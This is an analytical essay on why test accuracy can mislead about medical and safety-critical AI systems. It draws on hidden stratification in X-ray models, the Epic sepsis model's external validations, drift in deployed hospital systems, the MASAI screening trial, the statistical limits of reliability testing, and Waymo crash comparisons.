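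He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain, and 80% had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Because drains are part of normal medical practice, this kind of shortcut may exist in every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on such a cue may perform well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

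A less extreme case is a model for detecting hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the dozen or so that the model missed. Doctors presumably want help with subtle fractures more than with obvious ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups:

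- Experts can list and label the important subgroups before the test, but they will find only the ones they think of.
- An expert can look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare one.
- An algorithm can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked for the drains, which were present in 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error cluster. It failed on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

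*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the attributes a developer has recorded, such as age or sex, don't always match the groups in which medical imaging models fail. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the usual breakdown by recorded attributes can't find failures that depend on properties of the image itself. Clustering can miss these failures too, because training encourages networks to ignore such incidental differences between images.

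### Unequal costs

Because accuracy counts every error equally, a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults within the remaining 1%, as Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021). A measure of expected harm has to give each kind of error its own weight:

$$H(f) = \sum_{g}\pi_g\,e_g(f)\,c_g$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of patients in group $g$, $e_g(f)$ is the model's error rate in that group, and $c_g$ is the harm caused by each error there. If every $c_g$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

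Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and 800 of them already have a drain, the same proportion as in the X-ray study. Model A finds 98% of the treated cases and 70% of the untreated ones. Model B finds 90% of both. Suppose also that missing an untreated case does 50 times as much harm as missing a treated one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated cases missed, of 800 | 16 | 80 |
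| Untreated cases missed, of 200 | 60 | 20 |
| Share of all cases found | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Total harm (missed treated case = 1) | 16 + 60 × 50 = 3,016 | 80 + 20 × 50 = 1,080 |

Model A has the better score but does almost three times as much harm as Model B. The weight of 50 is invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, so doctors who disagree about the exact weight could still agree on the model. Model A misses 64 fewer treated cases but 40 more untreated ones, so Model B is safer whenever an untreated case counts for more than 1.6 treated ones (64 divided by 40).

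Weighting errors can also show that a weak result is tolerable. On the bone and joint X-rays, a model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent finding. But evaluators can only weight a group's errors this way if they have identified the group.

### Does familiar accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

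One argument for held-out testing is that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, and there is good evidence for this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on held-out data and on data that differed from it, such as rebuilt test sets, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, on scales that stretch the differences near 0% and 100%. In most comparisons, the points lay almost on a straight line, which explained at least 94% of the variation between models. Neural networks, much older methods, and models with different settings or amounts of training data all fell on the same line.

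The models largely kept their ranking, but their accuracy figures did not carry over, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test sets. Until someone tests several models in a new setting, nobody knows whether accuracy there has a linear relationship with accuracy on the original test, or what that relationship is.

In the study's medical data, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy on familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals' images largely to how each hospital stains and scans the tissue. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

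The models that do best on familiar data can even do worst on changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this result from experiments on handwritten digits and satellite images in which the data contained both a shortcut and many wrong labels. On the satellite images, models that did better on familiar data also did better on changed data, as is usual, if training stopped before they had fitted all the wrong labels.

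Medical data can meet both conditions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that only 60% of the degenerative joint disease cases in the bone and joint dataset were labeled abnormal. Shortcuts are also common. The experiments don't show that the reversal happens with hospital models, but in the pneumonia study, the versions with the best held-out scores did worst in Indiana for a similar reason.

### Large pretrained models

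Most of these experiments are from 2018 to 2021, and many of the models were small by today's standards. Developers now often start with a large model already trained on a huge, general dataset and train it further on their own cases. This might remove some of the faults, since a model trained on more varied data is less likely to rely on a shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues tested an early version of this idea with BiT, an image model pretrained on about 300 million pictures. They trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, with different random choices each time. On pixelated pictures, BiT's average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and the standard deviation between copies was 0.8 points, compared with 2.4. On pictures with reduced contrast, BiT's average was also higher, at 46.2% compared with 9.1%, but its copies varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared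 with 0.8. Pretraining made the models far more robust on average, but the copies still differed from one another. Miller and colleagues found that, for the cancer images, pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

Recent papers still treat these faults as unsolved. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as quite common across machine learning benchmarks and warns that high average accuracy can hide unacceptable results for some groups. Like the two 2026 papers on medical images, it makes this point in a review of earlier research. The papers are therefore good evidence that researchers still worry about the problem, but weak evidence of how often the newest models have it. A developer who claims that pretraining has fixed these faults in a particular model should have to show that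 it has.

### Can a test set be representative?

Some of these faults would be easier to find if the test set contained every kind of case in its true proportion. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that such a test set is probably unattainable for images in many fields. A random sample supports conclusions about a whole population, but nobody can list all the images that a car's camera might record and draw from them at random. Developers instead collect the images they can find for each category, and images that are easy to find may also be easy to classify.

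Goldman and Tsotsos express the resulting error with a formula from sampling theory:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}[\rho^2]\times\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2$$

MSE is the expected squared difference between the measured accuracy and the true one, $N$ is the number of possible images, $n$ is the number in the test set, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's results from image to image. The important term is $\rho$, the correlation between an image's presence in the test set and the model's success on it. For a random sample, $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ is $1/(N-1)$, so $N$ nearly cancels out and the error shrinks as the test set grows. For any other sample, nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the test set alone, and in the worst case the error doesn't shrink however many images the developer adds.

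The worst case is possible, but Goldman and Tsotsos draw too much from it. They calculate that with a correlation of 0.1, a developer would have to test half of all possible images to get within five points of the true accuracy. Yet by their own bound, $\rho^2$ can't exceed $n/(N-n)$, so a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains about 1% of all possible images. No real test set comes close to that, so the calculation doesn't apply to any of them. They are still right that more data can't repair a biased selection, and that the size of the bias is unknown without outside information. The bias may be small, but it may also be large, as the 14-point spread between the rebuilt ImageNet test sets showed.

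Goldman and Tsotsos also concede an exception that covers many medical uses. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year, and if next year's X-rays are much the same, they serve as a random sample of the cases the hospital cares about. The argument applies weakly to a hospital that tests a model on its own patients, more strongly to a developer who sells a model to hundreds of hospitals after testing it at three, and most strongly to a car maker whose vehicles may meet almost anything on the road. Even the single hospital's test is reliable only if its scanners and patients stay the same.

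They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This can reveal faults that testing on a representative sample would miss. A full year of X-rays from one hospital would include the chest drains in their true proportion, and a model that looked for drains would score well. But knowing that a model looks for drains isn't enough to estimate how many untreated patients it will miss. Someone still has to collect enough X-rays of untreated patients and count the model's errors.

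## How have well-tested models performed in use?

Researchers have counted the errors of a few models after hospitals began using them. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the best-known of these models based on the developer's own test.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illnesses. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for every patient every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on about 405,000 hospital visits or stays at three health systems, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

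In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have found 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was better than chance, but not by much. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so doctors had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

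Singh attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A model can do well on such a test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but its alert is then of little use to that doctor. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic's score may therefore have been a fair estimate of how well the model recognised cases that doctors had recognised and billed for, which was not what hospitals needed to know.

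Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold to its own staff. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the model would have missed more than 67% of the cases at a higher threshold, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC.

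Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but did not receive antibiotics in time. They are the right patients to count, because an alert is most useful when the doctor hasn't already acted. However, according to figures in Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, 40% of the 1,709 sepsis patients without an alert, or about 680 people, also did not get timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients whom doctors treated late. Staff would have had to answer 6,971 alerts to reach those 183 patients, or 38 alerts for each one.

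Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are a more relevant measure than AUROC, since hospitals buy the model to prevent them. But we can't tell from an association how much of the reduction came from the alerts and how much from other changes in sepsis care.

Later tests had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first version of the model over 922,754 cases. Results differed greatly between hospitals, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. In two county emergency departments in 2023, the alert detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. Its specificity was 95.3%, but any alert that rarely goes off has a high specificity,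 and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* concludes that a random alert would have had a similar one.

Epic's model for unplanned readmissions came closer to its reported performance. In the same meta-analysis, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 at other hospitals, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that adds together many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version at four American health systems, which recorded its scores on 227,091 encounters as they happened. All four had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare the systems, Wong and colleagues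 set the threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites had found AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the independent results were about as good. For the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

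The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarer there.

These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model found 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total.

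A model's measured performance also depends on what counts as one test case. A patient may receive hundreds of risk scores during one stay. Evaluation per patient counts one high score at any time before sepsis as a success, while evaluation per score requires each score to be high when sepsis is near and low when it isn't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score for the new version. Counted per score, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both AUROCs are correct, but the lower one is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

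Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and the alerts may have prompted those orders. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version and that 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, were using the second.

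### Pictures that a model can't read

The sepsis dispute was about how well the model predicted. But a model that predicts well can still be of limited use if it doesn't get the input it needs.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Several companies sell models that detect it in photographs of the eye. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 900 participants in which one such system, working without a specialist, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system met the targets the investigators had set in advance.

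Google's system for the same disease ran into practical difficulties in Thai clinics. In a field study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues found that its usefulness there depended on image quality and the clinics' workflow. A test on good photographs doesn't measure how unreadable ones affect the number of cases missed or the specialists' workload. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases on readable photographs, but a clinic can't get a readable photograph of one patient in five. If nobody else examines those patients, the model will find only 72% of all cases. If the clinic sends them all to a specialist, it may miss fewer cases but will save less of the specialists' time than planned.

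*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) lists other things that could vary in the Thai programme, including the queues and who operated the equipment. Clinics can observe all of these immediately, whereas a specialist's verdict on the same photograph takes days or weeks.

### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa followed four systems within a single large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use, whereas most evaluations compare one hospital with another. All four had met their acceptance criteria beforehand. Nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, thresholds or purpose during that time. Each cell in the table gives the results from validation, the first six months of use and the rest of the period, in that order.

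| System and what it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, based on scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

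System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen little reason for concern. By then the calibration slope had dropped to 0.88. It later fell to 0.71, while the intercept moved from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept came from the same regression, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a true risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% to a true risk of about 8%. A ward that acted above a fixed risk threshold would have chosen the wrong patients more often.

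Kopanitsa describes calibration as the earlier and more consistent failure. This fits Systems A, B and C but not System D. In the first six months, System D's AUROC fell by 0.03, while its calibration slope of 0.95 was still compatible with no change. System D also had the largest overall fall in AUROC.

Kopanitsa then looked for measurements that were associated with the calibration slope. Missing inputs had the most consistent association. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope, and in the other three systems the fall was between 0.21 and 0.38. Late data had a similar association in every system except C. Changes in patients' demographics had almost no association, with values of 0.03 to 0.06 that were not distinguishable from zero. Changes in how common the outcome was were somewhat associated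 with the slope in Systems A and B.

In the two systems used in acute care, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and records that staff had not yet completed. Later data entry is a plausible mechanism. For example, if nurses start entering blood pressure at the end of a shift instead of at the bedside, the model uses older information even though the patients are the same. A hospital that monitored only its patients' age and sex would miss this change.

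These results warrant caution. Kopanitsa analysed existing records from one organisation and did not name the systems, so nobody else can check the results or find out whether other hospitals had the same experience with the same products. The associations also don't establish that missing data caused the decline. Each system was observed for at most two years, and quantities that each drift in one direction over the same period tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. However, Kopanitsa's main statistical model adjusted for time, and the results held when any one of the four systems was left out.

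Kopanitsa excluded any systems that had been retrained or given a new threshold, so the results describe models that nobody maintained. Organisations also tend to deploy models that happened to score well in validation, so some of the early decline could be regression to the mean. This can't easily explain why performance kept falling after the sixth month. Finally, if System A's warnings led staff to prevent some transfers to intensive care, its high predictions would look exaggerated even though the model had worked as intended.

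Kopanitsa did not measure whether any patient was harmed. The study is good evidence that a system's performance can drift from its test results even when nobody changes the system, but the size of the drift may be quite different elsewhere.

### A success in breast cancer screening

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a model gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist.

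Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them reveals the cancers that screening missed. A set of past mammograms can reveal these only if the women were followed for long enough.

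| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The protocol allowed the interval cancer rate in the AI group to be up to 20% higher before the method counted as worse. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial passed, though the upper limit was close to the permitted 1.20. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

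Some reports claimed more than the trial showed. The news site ecancer said that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. But the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates includes 1, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported method does not miss many more cancers than the old one, and weaker evidence that it misses fewer.

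The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. In groups of about 53,000 women each, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and finding those earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those women would have harmed them without any benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints included neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers.

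Similar methods have done well in other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women for further tests. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. These studies did not assign women at random, so they are weaker evidence than MASAI, but they make it less likely that MASAI's result was specific to Sweden.

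Randomised trials have also favoured AI in colonoscopy, where a model points out possible growths on the video during the examination. In a trial of 685 patients described in Sánchez's review, the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI. Sánchez also reports that after one group of doctors began using such a system routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall comes from a single before-and-after comparison and may have other causes. If it is real, doctors at a hospital whose system breaks down could find fewer adenomas than they did before the hospital bought it, and testing the model alone would not predict this.

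Mammography may be an easier use than sepsis prediction. Screening units take images in much the same way for every woman, whether or not anyone suspects cancer, whereas hospitals order more tests for patients doctors are already worried about. A radiologist can also dismiss a false mark while reading an image they would have read anyway, but a false sepsis alert takes a nurse or doctor away from other work.

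### How typical are these cases?

The published record is too thin to show how often well-tested models disappoint in use. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of them (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and a separate count of peer-reviewed publications also came to twelve. For three of the 1,357 devices (0.2%), researchers had evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

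Lunde rightly calls this a profound validation gap. Nobody has shown whether the other 1,354 devices help patients. Even if all three evaluated devices had worked, the share of devices that benefit patients could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%.

Lunde searched one trial registry and one database of medical papers, so the figure excludes studies recorded only elsewhere. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. For software that measures heart volume on a scan, a comparison with careful hand measurements may be enough. The lack of trials is more worrying for a device whose output decides who gets treatment.

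The failures that become widely known are not a random sample either. The Michigan team tested Epic's model partly because so many hospitals were using it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Singh became curious about such products after his health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. Nobody had independently validated the sepsis model, though the hospital already had a licence for it. His team had the patient records and the skills to do so. Researchers are much less likely to test an obscure model at a small hospital, and journalists are less likely to report a finding that it works as advertised.

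Published cases could make failure look much more common than it is. Suppose that hospitals use 1,000 models and that 100 of them perform badly. If researchers publish studies of 20% of the bad models but only 2% of the good ones, readers will see 20 failures and 18 successes, and may conclude that more than half of all models fail, when only one in ten does.

The bias can also favour successes. Developers have good reason to pay for trials of the products they trust most, and hospitals with the staff to run a trial may be better than others at using a model. If the two percentages were reversed, readers would see 180 successes and two failures. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them locally, and a hospital that doesn't check a tool can't report that it failed. These objections apply less to Kopanitsa's four systems, which were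 included because they met written criteria, not because they were notorious or promising. But four systems in one organisation are far too few to estimate how often models fail.

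## How much testing would a claim of safety need?

Trials and follow-up studies measure a model after people have begun to rely on it. Before then, a developer usually has to claim that dangerous errors are rare, and often the only evidence is a test in which none occurred. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the number of cases in the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on each case with probability $p$, and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through $n$ cases without such an error is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

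$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of that size would produce at least one failure.

A system that makes no dangerous errors in ten thousand test cases could therefore still have a dangerous error rate of 0.03%, or 300 in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is. With $n$ test cases, one dangerous error raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. For ten thousand cases, one error means a bound of about 470 in a million uses.

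Only cases where the error could have happened count towards $n$. A model that finds all 100 untreated collapsed lungs in a test set may still miss 3% of such patients, no matter how many other X-rays the set contains.

### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains how engineers turn this into a maximum failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If the design has 100 potential catastrophic failures, each should happen at most about once in a billion hours.

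By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

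They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to six experimental programs and assumed it would continue to the target. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

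Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If three versions each failed independently once in a thousand cases, all three would fail together only once in a billion. However, experiments showed that the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Models trained on the same hospital's data seem at least as likely to share their mistakes.

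Butler and Finelli's calculation gives shorter testing times for systems that receive few inputs, because testers can run these systems faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if it were tested at ten inputs a second. Many medical models are closer to this kind of system than to a flight computer, since a hospital can run them on archived scans. But the test would need more than 400 million cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each one.

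Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000. To show even that rate, testers must draw cases with exactly the probabilities those cases have in real operation, and by the rule of three they need 30,000 cases without a failure. Engineers have used such tests to assess a protection system for a nuclear reactor.

Extremely reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Operators learned how reliable the switches were by running very many of them for a long time, which is acceptable when a failure causes an outage but not when it causes a plane crash.

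### How far would a car have to drive?

Driving falls between medicine and aviation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles an autonomous car would have to cover to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. With $R$ for the probability of getting through one mile without a death and $C$ for the desired confidence, they use the same reasoning as the rule of three:

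$$C = 1 - R^n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to put an upper bound on its death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 400 years to drive.

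Claims about injury rates are much easier to test, because human drivers cause about 70 times as many injuries as deaths. The table shows how much failure-free testing each claim needs at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most one dangerous error in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| At most one dangerous error in 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
| No more injuries than human drivers cause (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
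| No more deaths than human drivers cause (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| At most one catastrophic aircraft failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by test driving them before sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became the company Waymo, which now runs a taxi service without drivers. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many local human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Some of the counts below are calculated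 from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers have published two earlier comparisons in peer-reviewed journals, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives its result as 79% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

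The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. Crash counts for autonomous cars and human drivers are hard to compare, because autonomous car companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes. To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Injuries were unknown in seven of the Waymo crashes, but counting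 all seven as injury crashes would still leave a reduction of about 72%.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Waymo's apparent safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS figure.

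Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so the comparison might mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. But Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared its cars with newer ones in a study of insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest generation of cars. The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Teoh and colleagues note that the benchmark includes drunk and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover, and that the average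 driver is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads.

Other differences are less serious or could favor either side. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving better. But this can't account for the 68% reduction, which includes crashes without injuries. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If its cars drive relatively more at night than people do, this makes them look worse than they are.

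Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important, Infobae reports. An average can hide a dangerous weakness, as it did for the untreated collapsed lungs. American accident investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Although seven pedestrian injuries instead of 93 is strong evidence about pedestrians in general, it is weak evidence about children near schools.

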